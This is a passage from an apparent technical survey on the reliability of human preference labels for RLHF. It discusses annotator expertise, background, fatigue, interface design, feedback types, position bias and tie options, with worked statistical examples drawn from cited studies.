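ln(P(correct) / P(wrong)) = b₀ + b₁ × expert + b₂ × hours + b₃ × position + person + item

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On the right, "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for everyone else, "hours" is the total time the person has worked on the task, and "position" is the number of items they have answered in the current session, in tens. The "person" term is how much better or worse this individual does than expected from these predictors, and the "item" term is how much easier or harder this item is than average. Statisticians call these two terms random because the model treats each as a draw from its own bell curve and estimates that curve's width.

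Suppose the estimate of b₃ is −0.10. Since exp(−0.10) is about 0.90, the odds of a right answer fall by about 10% with every ten further items in a session, for the same person with the same experience on an equally hard item. Someone who starts a session with 80% accuracy (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to about 71% after 50 items.

To study self-consistency, the researcher can use the same model to predict whether a person's second answer to a repeated item matches the first. For ratings, a linear version of the model works. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) uses one for experts' scores of simulated counselling sessions, with separate random terms for the evaluator and the transcript.

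"Hours" captures practice and "position" captures tiredness, but the two rise together during a person's first session, so the study needs several sessions per person to separate their effects. Some people also tire faster than others, so the model should let b₃ vary between people. Otherwise, the margin of error for b₃ will be too small. Adding people improves the precision of b₁ more than adding items per person does, as in the earlier sample-size example.

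#### Why the item terms matter

In the earlier invented example, a manager sent most of the hard items to experts, who scored 83% overall against the novices' 85%. A regression without any measure of difficulty gives b₁ = −0.15, which makes expertise appear to lower accuracy slightly. When the regression includes difficulty, b₁ rises to about 0.76, so an expert's odds of being right are roughly double a novice's on equally hard items.

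Usually nobody has marked the hard items in advance, so the item terms have to estimate difficulty from the answers. This works only if experts and novices answered some of the same items. Even then, the correction is incomplete when each item has few answers, because the model assumes that an item's difficulty is unrelated to who received it, but the manager assigned items by difficulty. A standard remedy is to add the share of each item's answers that came from experts as another predictor. The coefficient b₁ then compares experts with novices on the same items.

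*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) fits two kinds of regression to people's labels of tweets. The annotator's gender had a significant effect in the plain regression, but not in the one that allowed for differences between tweets and languages.

#### How much people differ

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, explained why, and two months later reviewed one another's answers and their own without knowing who had written them. The researchers tried two definitions of an error. The table shows how likely an error was in a typical case, and how likely it was when the item or the person was one standard deviation worse than average.

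| What counts as an error | Typical case | Harder item | More error-prone person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the group's consensus | 18% | 32% | 23% |
| Giving an answer that the same person later rejects | 7% | 8% | 21% |

Errors depended mostly on the item under the first definition and almost entirely on the person under the second. The figures for people are rough because there were only four annotators. Even so, the difference is a reason to check what researchers counted as noise when they report that "most noise comes from the items".

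### Experts and general annotators

MultiPref should be a good dataset for studying expertise, because two experts and two crowdworkers judged every comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the experts had a graduate degree in a relevant field. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 of the 10,461 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these comparisons, and they differed on 23.6% when ties were counted as a third answer.

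The choice of group did not change the overall ranking of the six chatbots in the data. Jha warns that this should not be reassuring, because the chatbots were fairly far apart. If ten chatbots had covered the same range, switching from experts to crowdworkers would have had an 86% chance of changing their order.

Ordinary inconsistency could produce the 9.2% even if expertise made no difference. If all four people independently pick the better answer 80% of the time and never call a tie, the two pairs will contradict each other on 11% of the items where each pair is unanimous. That much noise is plausible, given that MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on half of all items. On another dataset, MT-Bench, Jha also compared the dataset's creators with experts recruited to judge it. The two groups' unanimous verdicts were opposed on 8.5% of 246 items, almost the same rate, though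 neither group consisted of crowd workers.

A simple check would be to regroup the four MultiPref answers into pairs of one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed pairs contradict each other as often as the original ones, expertise is not the cause. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. This hints at a real difference between the groups, but it could also happen if the crowdworkers were merely less erratic than the experts.

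#### Judging literary writing

The gap is much clearer in fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and chatbots to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 people from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers recruited online compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The percentages in the first row are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

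| AI excerpts came from | Trained writers preferred the AI's writing | General readers preferred the AI's writing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| A chatbot further trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

In the first row, reward models trained on the two groups' judgements would have learned opposite preferences. General readers hardly agreed with one another (kappa 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers), so a small sample of them could easily have missed the group's overall preference. The trained writers' judgement is not a neutral standard, though, because they had also written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but they may have favoured the style that writing programmes teach.

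*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar divide across five datasets. Lay readers mostly favoured readable texts with rich sentence structure, while experts gave more weight to how a text developed its theme and varied its style. This looks more like a difference in taste than in accuracy, and whose taste should count depends on who will read the chatbot's stories.

#### Emotional support

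Expertise has less predictable effects on judgements of emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. One dissenter is a low threshold for disagreement, and adding crowdworkers makes it easier to meet. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality measured. Researchers therefore can't assume that experts will rate AI more harshly than other people do.

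#### What difference expertise makes to training

Nobody in these studies trained separate reward models on experts' and crowdworkers' labels. Jha expects the disagreements to carry over into reward models but did not test this, and Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their chatbots on books, not on the readers' choices. The nearest evidence comes from *RE-PO* (2025), which estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and gives unreliable ones less weight. Two chatbots trained this way did better than when trained with ordinary Direct Preference Optimization. Most annotators were estimated to be reliable, but the comparison does not show whether the unreliable minority were crowdworkers.

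The missing experiment could be run on MultiPref by drawing one expert label and one crowdworker label for every comparison, then comparing the reward models trained on each set as described in the previous section. Factual questions would be the best place to start. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the collection of a preference dataset, reports that people without specialist knowledge found some pairs hard to judge, and that people working alone did worse than people working with language models, particularly on objective questions. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore disappear if everyone can look up the facts.

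### Background and personality

There is fairly good evidence that an annotator's background helps predict which answers they prefer, but only very weak evidence that it helps predict how consistently they answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the second possibility with a mixed-effects model of 97 annotators from PluriHarms. They tried to predict each person's inconsistency ratio from race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological questionnaire scores, among other traits. No trait was statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding the traits hardly reduced the unexplained variation, and they found the same in PRISM. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators by their characteristics.

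Traits could explain little, because lasting differences between annotators made up only about 11% of the variation left in the PluriHarms model. Differences between themes, such as privacy and child harm, made up about half. The largest estimated effect of a trait was that women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.09. The standard deviation between annotators was also about 0.09, so the study can't rule out an effect of about one standard deviation. But rejecting annotators on the basis of a trait would remove little inconsistency if they differ so little.

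The outcome measure, the inconsistency ratio, is a more serious weakness because, as explained earlier, it partly reflects how strict people are and how well they tell mild prompts from severe ones. Traits might still predict whether someone gives the same answer to the same question twice. Testing that would require repeated items and the regression described above, with the traits in place of expertise.

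The largest study of how background affects what people like is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026). They work for Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, and collected judgements from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chatted with two anonymous chatbots at once about a topic of their choice, then picked the better one. The researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate an overall strength for each of the 28 chatbots, with adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. This helps to separate the effect of being young, for example, from that of being a Democrat.

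Chatbot rankings varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

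Some of this movement is due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to separate. Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about coding, the chatbots' ranks could differ by age even if everyone had the same taste. Item terms can't correct for this when every conversation is different. A follow-up study could show the same conversations to people of all ages.

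Even if the age difference is entirely one of taste, it doesn't show how reliable people's answers are. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old can prefer different chatbots and each make the same choice every time. A developer therefore has to recruit people of different ages to represent the public, and check directly whether each person answers consistently if reliability matters.

### What is known about fatigue

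Lambert lists how repetitive labelling affects people's preferences as one of the field's open questions. The most detailed measurements come from a related task, labelling the sentiment of tweets. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) recorded the time of every label as three students worked through 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about two months later.

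The researchers suspect that two of the students slipped into "autopilot", because their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 over the project. But shuffling the final labels into random order would produce runs of about 1.6, so a moderate change in the mix of tweets could explain the increase. Working faster was not the problem, since the students sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high.

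The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines spread the later work over more days. Another explanation is that the students sometimes worked side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but three people working separately would rarely label the same tweet within a minute, and these three did so 901 times. If they discussed the tweets, that raised the early agreement, and the later decline is weak evidence of fatigue.

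*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when people made simple comparisons of chatbot answers, and by 0.03 per hour when they used a new system of sliders. These figures are weaker still, because each method had only five annotators and the paper does not define "quality".

In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated annotators whose accuracy dropped by 2% or 4% with each level of fatigue. A program that considered mood and fatigue when choosing who should label each item got fewer wrong labels than one that used only past accuracy. This suggests that good scheduling would help if fatigue worked as it did in the simulation. The size of the drop was an assumption, so the results don't show how much real people's accuracy falls.

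### A shift that everyone shares

Fatigue may change what annotators prefer as well as causing extra mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress could shift preferences in this way, which they call rater state bias. For instance, someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse and suicide might start to favour replies that offer immediate comfort over replies that move on to practical advice. The authors have no data from preference annotators, so they rely on evidence that content moderators, who often work for the same kinds of contractors, suffer psychological strain.

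Their main argument is about averaging. Suppose that rested annotators choose the comforting reply half the time, that 20% of labels come from people under strain, and that strain raises their chance of choosing comfort by 15 percentage points. The overall share is then

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

Like other systematic errors, this shift does not average out. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same workplace would only make the 53% figure more precise. This can happen even if the annotators don't influence one another.

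A reward model that fits the 53% exactly gives the comforting reply an advantage of ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. In theory, training the chatbot then multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. At λ = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the size of the original shift is a guess, but the reasoning holds for any shift in one direction.

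Agreement between annotators may not reveal that strain has biased their choices. If each annotator has a 50% chance of choosing comfort, two of them agree half the time. If strain raises that chance to 70% for everyone, they agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the data look better. Held-out accuracy may also miss the bias if the held-out labels come from the same strained people.

#### Testing for it

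Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a first study comparing the emotional style of three versions of a public chatbot. They acknowledge that it could show whether their measures of style work, but not whether the annotators' state had any effect. A new study with a good log could test their most direct prediction, which is that annotators prefer unconditional comfort more as they are exposed to more distressing material.

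To test whether position in a session affects how often annotators choose the more comforting reply, the researcher marks in advance which reply in each pair is more comforting and runs the regression above with "chose the comforting reply" as the outcome. The predictors should include position in the session and the share of distressing prompts among the last 20 or so items. The software should shuffle the items, because otherwise a run of distressing prompts late in the day could look like an effect of tiredness. The person terms are important because people who tire easily may stop early, leaving hardier annotators in the later positions.

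**Repeated items.** Each person judges some pairs twice, once early in a session and once late. They judge half of these pairs early first, and the other half late in one session and then early in the next, which balances out any effect of having seen the pair before. If people are merely inconsistent, they should choose comfort only in the late judgement about as often as only in the early one. Suppose the two judgements differ in 60 cases, and in 40 of them the person chose comfort only in the late judgement. The surplus of 20 (40 − 20) has a standard error of about √60 = 7.7, so z is 2.6, or somewhat less if a few people account for most of the changes.

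Repeating items can reveal a shift that everyone shares, because each annotator's answers are compared with their own earlier ones. If the annotators were already under strain on the first day, this comparison won't show the effect, so the study also needs a group that answers the same items without doing the distressing work.

**Breaks.** If annotators choose when to rest, they will probably do so when they feel worst, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the break from the effect of whatever prompted it. The software can instead give a random half of the annotators a break after 30 items and the other half a break after 60. Between items 31 and 60, the only systematic difference between the groups is that one has had a break.

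The results can help to distinguish annotators who have become careless from annotators whose preferences have changed:

| Measurement | Carelessness | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Factual calibration items | More errors late in the session | Little change |
| Repeated items | Answers change in both directions | Answers change mostly in one direction |
| Agreement between people | Falls | May fall, stay the same or rise |
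| After a short break | Accuracy recovers | May not recover if the strain has built up over weeks |

Showing some annotators extra distressing material just to make an experiment cleaner would be hard to justify. If a project has to label such material anyway, the researcher can randomise when each annotator sees it and let annotators skip items without losing pay. Skips are also evidence, because the annotators most affected by the material may be the ones who avoid it.

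## Effects of the interface and the type of feedback

The effects of an interface should be easier to establish than those of age or expertise, because researchers can randomly assign people an interface. Yet Lambert describes interface design as "more of an art than a science", because few studies have measured how subtle changes affect people's behaviour. The available experiments show fairly clearly that people answer differently when the interface changes, but they provide much less evidence about which interface is best.

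### The layout and wording of the question

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested five layouts for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The study randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to the layouts, and each of the 3,000 tweets got labels from three people in every layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
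| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the largest gaps. Layout A produced 6.7 percentage points fewer hate-speech labels than layout D. Each person labelled about 49 tweets. If we assume a within-person correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier sample-size example, the gap is still about four times its standard error. The 1.4-point gap in hate speech between B and C is much less secure. Kern and colleagues report it as highly significant (t = 5.93), but a simple calculation gives only 2.1 if all the answers were independent, and 0.9 with that correlation.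 (Both layouts used the same tweets, so the true precision is somewhat better than this.)

Layout A needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common in practice. Its figures may be low because people ticked one label and moved on, even when both applied. Seeing the two labels side by side may also have made people distinguish them too sharply. The researchers regret not testing a version of A with the buttons in reverse order, which would have shown whether the first position mattered.

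The differences also appeared in the predictions of BERT, a small language model, when the researchers trained it on each layout's labels. On offensive language, the model trained on layout A agreed less with the other four models (alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four did with one another (0.86 to 0.90). No layout was clearly the best to train on. When the test labels came from layout A, models scored unusually well on hate speech and unusually badly on offensive language, whichever layout they had trained on. If the researchers had tested each model only on its own layout's labels, they could not have separated this effect from the quality of the training data.

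The wording of a question can also change the standard people apply. In a simulated driving game, one clip might show a car collecting coins, and another might show it heading efficiently for a goal it reaches only after the clip ends. People judging by total reward would prefer the first clip, while people judging by the quality of the decisions would prefer the second. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge by whichever standard the learning algorithm assumes. Showing people the relevant numbers or training them to apply the standard brought their choices close to it. Changing only the question had significant effects for some standards and settings but not for others. The training transferred poorly to a new game, where people's choices did not conform to one of the standards at all, possibly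 because the procedure tired them.

A researcher who measures a higher β with a new interface should check the interface's instructions. β may be higher because people could see the clips better, or because they learned from the instructions the formula that the researcher uses to score the clips.

### The same robot in virtual reality and on a flat screen

De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people compare paths that a robot took around obstacles and a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs, in random order, in three formats: virtual reality, a video from above and a video from the standing person's viewpoint. They had to pick one path each time.

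| Interfaces compared | Same choice | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and view from above | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| View from above and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. But nobody judged a pair twice on the same interface, so some or all of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, even though the interface stayed the same. That study used chatbot answers and a longer gap between judgments, so it is only a rough benchmark.

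The missing repeats would have allowed a useful calculation. For a given pair, let p be the probability that someone picks the first path on one interface and q the probability on the other. If the answers are otherwise independent, then

average agreement within each interface − agreement between interfaces = average of (p − q)²

If people also agree with themselves 69% of the time on a single interface, the left side is zero and the interface made no difference. If they agree with themselves 75% of the time, the left side is 0.06, so switching interfaces typically changes the probability of a choice by about √0.06, or 24 percentage points.

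The researchers also report considerable variation between people. But each person had only 25 pairs, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, enough to account for nearly all of the variation in the first row.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect. When people chose differently on a flat screen, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths, some of which passed closer to the person. Random inconsistency should not favour one kind of path, but de Heuvel and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

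The researchers then trained a reward model and a robot policy on the answers from each interface. The policy trained on answers from virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the policy trained on answers from the view above and 1.25 metres for a policy trained without human feedback. This fits the choices people made, but the comparison seems to rest on a single policy per interface, so each interface provides only one data point, however many scenes its policy was tested in.

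Participants felt more confident in virtual reality, and most ranked it as the most useful interface, but neither finding shows that their answers were more reliable.

### Six ways to rate and rank

Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six interfaces on two tasks in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in October 2026). Participants guided a program towards either better summaries of news articles or better colours in photos. In each round they judged the program's latest results, and an optimiser used their answers to choose the settings for the next round. This is simpler than training a reward model and a policy, but the person's job is much the same.

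| Interface | What the person does | Ties | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slider | Rates one result | Not applicable | For ratings |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two | Yes | For pairs |
| Several sliders | Rates several results | Yes | For ratings |
| Strict ranking | Puts several results in order | No | For rankings |
| Ranking with ties | Puts several results in order | Yes | For rankings |
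| Ranking with distances | Places several results on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent" | Yes | For rankings |

All six interfaces had an "I don't know" option. Each person used one interface for one task, with 30 people for each combination of interface and task. The researchers used the usage logs to measure decision time per round and per result, the number of rounds, the number of moves made while ranking, ties, and "I don't know" answers. They measured satisfaction with a questionnaire.

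**Speed.** People took longer over a list than over a pair, but a ranked list of summaries took no longer per result. Ou and colleagues say the same about photos, although their results table shows a significant difference. People needed more rounds with the single slider than with the pairwise choice in both tasks.

**Uncertainty.** People who had to produce a strict ranking of summaries answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could declare ties. In the statistical model, a typical participant gives about one such answer in every six articles when ties are allowed and one per article when they are not. For photos, the estimate was about twice as often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people evidently used "I don't know" to mean "equally good" when they could not declare a tie. Ranking with distances produced the most ties, but comparing it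 with the pairwise choice on this measure is unfair because a list of four results contains six pairs that could tie.

**Outcome quality.** Ou and colleagues state that ranking with distances achieved the highest utility in both tasks. Their statistics support this for photos but not for summaries, where it scored about the same as the other two rankings and significantly lower than the pairwise choice. For the pairwise and ranking interfaces, "utility" is the optimiser's own estimate of how much the person liked the results, so it is not an independent check.

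**Satisfaction.** People's satisfaction did not differ significantly between ranking with distances and pairwise choice in either task. With photos, however, they rated their feedback 14 points clearer on a 100-point scale when they ranked with distances.

Ou and colleagues recommend ranked lists with distances when a project has room for only a few questions, and pairwise choices when speed matters most. They advise against single sliders for repeated judgements, and they want every interface to include "tie" and "I don't know" as answers.

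The case for ties and "I don't know" is stronger than the case for distances, because the study used three different optimisers. Different results from the pairwise choice and a ranked list may therefore come from the interface or the optimiser. Each optimiser beat random search on artificial problems, but this does not show that they work equally well with people's answers. Comparing the three ranking interfaces is fairer because they shared an optimiser, and there distances had a small advantage for photos (p = 0.03) and none for summaries. The pairwise and ranking optimisers also threw away ties and "I don't know" answers, so the study could not measure how much a better optimiser would gain from them.

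The exclusions may also have biased the comparison. The researchers kept 360 of the 635 participants. One rule removed people who spent three seconds or less on any round of summaries, or one second or less on any round of photos. People with a single slider have less to read in each round and complete more rounds than people with a list, so they have more chances to break this rule. The paper gives only the total number of exclusions, without a breakdown by interface, so readers can't check for this bias.

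### Judging whole groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, describes an interface for comparing groups of robot clips. A circular chart shows up to about 200 clips, sorted into clusters of similar behaviour. The user picks two clusters, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The chart also suggests comparisons on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

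Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning trained Hopper, the one-legged robot, for 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | – | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |

The difference in reward between the interfaces was not statistically significant. The groupwise interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, but a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the interfaces were equally good. Users found the groupwise interface more efficient but harder to use, and one of the most successful users called it "more cognitively demanding".

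#### Why the extra preferences are not independent

The 86.7% increase is in the number of pairs, not the number of decisions users made. When a user prefers a group of eight clips to a group of five, the software turns that judgement into eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. If the user has misread the groups, all eight pairs may be wrong. Even a correct judgement can produce wrong pairs. If one group's clips have rewards of 9, 8 and 2 and the other's have 5, 4 and 3, the first group is better on average, but a pair that matches the 2 with the 5 will train the reward model to prefer the worse clip.

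The design effect from the sample-size calculation gives a rough estimate of how much correlated errors reduce the value of the extra pairs. If each judgement yields four pairs whose errors have a correlation of 0.29, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.29 = 1.87, and the four pairs are worth only 4 / 1.87 = 2.1 independent ones. A design effect of that size cancels the whole 86.7% gain. The formula is only a guide to the pairs' value for training, because the true correlation is unknown and the formula was made for averages such as the error rate. It also leaves out the similarity between clips in a cluster, which makes several pairs from the same two clusters mostly repeat the same information.

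Kompatscher and colleagues ran into this problem when they used every possible pair, as an earlier system had. Groups of eight and five, for example, give 40 pairs. The robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour, so the researchers cut the number of pairs to the size of the larger group.

#### Quantity or quality?

Their simulation helps to separate the two. A program simulated the user on six tasks, with five training runs for each method. In "plain" groupwise comparison, the simulated user followed the software's suggestions, while in the "interactive" version it chose its own groups. For the last column, the researchers limited all the methods to the same number of preferences. Scores are scaled so that the middle half of all results runs from 0 to 1.

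| Method | Average preferences, no limit | Final reward compared with pairs, no limit | Score with equal numbers of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | – | 0.582 |
| Plain groupwise | 1,209 | 41% higher (not significant) | −0.003 |
| Interactive groupwise | 690 | 69% higher | 0.920 |

With three times as many preferences, plain groupwise comparison did somewhat better than pairs. With equal numbers it did significantly worse. Its advantage therefore came from quantity, and each preference taught the reward model less than an ordinary comparison did. (The equal-numbers test is hard on it in one respect, because a person needs fewer judgements to produce the same number of grouped preferences.)

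The interactive version kept its lead with equal numbers, although its advantage over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The choice of clips seems to have helped it. But the simulated user chose groups by looking up their true rewards and covering the range from bad to good evenly. A person has to estimate those rewards by eye, and the ten experts chose their own groups only about a third of the time. The simulation shows what a well-informed user could achieve with the chart, and most annotators may do much worse.

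### Ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

Changing the type of feedback also changes the interface, the effort each answer takes and the information it contains. The broadest comparison so far is the 2025 study by Metz and colleagues, which covers ten simulated environments. All of its results come from simulated feedback, and the table shows what replaced the human.

| Type | What the program supplied | What a person would find harder |
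|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the clip's true reward | Using the scale the same way every time |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher true reward, with near-ties left out | Near-ties, which real data contain |
| Correction | An expert agent's behaviour from the same starting point, kept only if it was better | Improving on the robot every time |
| Demonstration | The best runs of expert agents | Steering a robot with many joints |
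| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar moments | Knowing that average |

A sixth type was a comparison of two such clusters. The two cluster-based types generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. This result is of little help in choosing which type to ask people for. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect, and no annotator could state the average reward of thousands of clusters.

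Each reward model also received 10,000 pieces of feedback, whatever the type. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. The same number of demonstrations would take far longer, and people might not be able to give them at all. A fair test for a real project would give each type of feedback the same number of hours of human time.

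When the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. They applied a similar amount of noise to every type, whereas Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate β to each type because people may be more reliable with some types than others. Combining the types by averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single type in HalfCheetah, a running robot, but no better than the average single type in Walker2d, a walking robot.

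There is less evidence from real people, and most of it concerns ratings and comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers that already had helpfulness ratings. The difference in ratings predicted their preferences well (a correlation of 0.90), but when two answers had the same rating on the five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can therefore capture differences that a coarse scale misses, though they may also capture something other than helpfulness, such as style. Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement in both formats, so comparisons are not necessarily more reliable, even if they allow finer distinctions.

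The human studies of corrections and demonstrations are too small or too specialised to support a ranking. Ghosal's study had only seven participants and used deliberately awkward controls for demonstrations, so it can't show which type is more reliable. *BlenDAgger* compared only two kinds of correction. Anyone choosing between types needs a pilot study that measures how long each type takes and how often people make mistakes with it.

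### How to test an interface change

*DxHF* is a good example of how to test a feedback interface. Its interface splits two chatbot answers into short claims, highlights the important ones and links those on the same topic. Each of 160 crowdworkers judged five conversations with this interface and five with an ordinary one, in counterbalanced order. They chose the reference answer 66.3% of the time with the DxHF interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one (p = 0.03), but took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

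A label from the new interface is worth about twice as much as one from the old, under the rule for trading quantity against quality. The new interface would then be worth using if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. This estimate is rough because the study used only ten conversations and the rule covers only random errors. The language model that picks the claims to highlight could also push everyone's answers in the same direction.

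A test of a new interface can follow these steps:

1. **Change one feature at a time.** Kompatscher and colleagues changed both the size of each judgement and the freedom to choose clips, and needed a simulation to separate them.
2. **Assign the order of interfaces by lot, and count everyone.** Log how many people give up or break an exclusion rule on each interface.
3. **Repeat some items on the same interface and others across interfaces.** The formula from the virtual-reality example then separates the effect of the interface from ordinary inconsistency.
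4. **Measure accuracy on calibration items** that give neither interface a built-in advantage, such as a displayed score.
5. **Count human decisions and hours** as well as the preferences that the software derives from them.
6. **Train reward models on the answers from equal numbers of hours**, and test them all on one trusted set. A second comparison with equal numbers of labels shows whether any gain comes from quality or quantity.

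Two features of the interface, the order of the options and the rule about ties, need checks of their own.

#### Screen order

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. They might tend to prefer whatever they read last, or stronger models might have written more of the second answers. Telling these explanations apart requires data in which the same pairs also appear in the opposite order.

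*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbots in several languages, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. This share alone doesn't reveal a bias, which depends on the direction of the changes. Suppose annotators judge 200 pairs in both orders, with these invented results:

| Choices in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same answer both times | 160 |
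| The left side both times | 30 |
| The right side both times | 10 |

Overall, people picked the left side in 55% of their choices. The test used earlier for tired annotators also applies here. The surplus of 20 among the 40 changes gives a z of 3.2, which is good evidence that people habitually picked left.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested an AI judge by repeating requests with the options in the same order and with the options swapped. The winner changed in 1.4% of cases when the order stayed the same and in almost 9% when it was swapped. In a second set of questions, swapping changed about as many verdicts, but the judge hardly favoured either position overall. Both the number of changes and any overall preference for one position are therefore worth reporting.

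If a rater habitually picks the answer on the left and one chatbot's answers always appear there, the reward model will learn to score that chatbot's style more highly. When the software randomises the sides, the habit still adds noise to the training data but doesn't favour any kind of answer.

#### Forced choices

If an interface has no tie button, annotators must pick a winner every time, and some of their picks are guesses. In *PARIKSHA*, when annotators judged that both chatbots had made things up, they picked a winner in 53% of cases and chose a tie in the other 47%. A forced choice would have recorded those ties as preferences.

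Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's total reward in their interface and asked volunteers to avoid "equal" answers. When volunteers could see no other difference between two clips, they may have chosen the one with the higher displayed reward.

Allowing ties can raise measured accuracy even when people judge no better. Suppose people judge 70 clear pairs with 90% accuracy and can only guess on 30 unclear ones. If they have to choose, they get 63 + 15 = 78 of 100 right. If they declare a tie on every unclear pair, they get 63 of the remaining 70 right, which is 90%. Counting each tie as half a correct answer gives 78% in both cases and makes the comparison fair.

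A researcher can test whether the tie button helps training by showing it on a random half of the items. If a reward model learns more from the half with the button, the forced answers were adding mostly noise. If it learns more from the half without the button, people probably had weak preferences that they didn't report when they could choose a tie.

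## Effects of the task and the stage of training

Some pairs are hard to judge whatever the interface. Mistakes become more likely when the options are close in quality, when they are long, when the annotator can't check the facts, and when several answers are good. A log can hold a variable for each:

| What makes the item hard | What to record | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference in quality | Gap in the known score, or how evenly a separate group of people splits | Don't use the same answers to measure both difficulty and disagreement |
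| Long outputs | Total words or seconds, which option is longer, and by how much | Longer answers may really be better |
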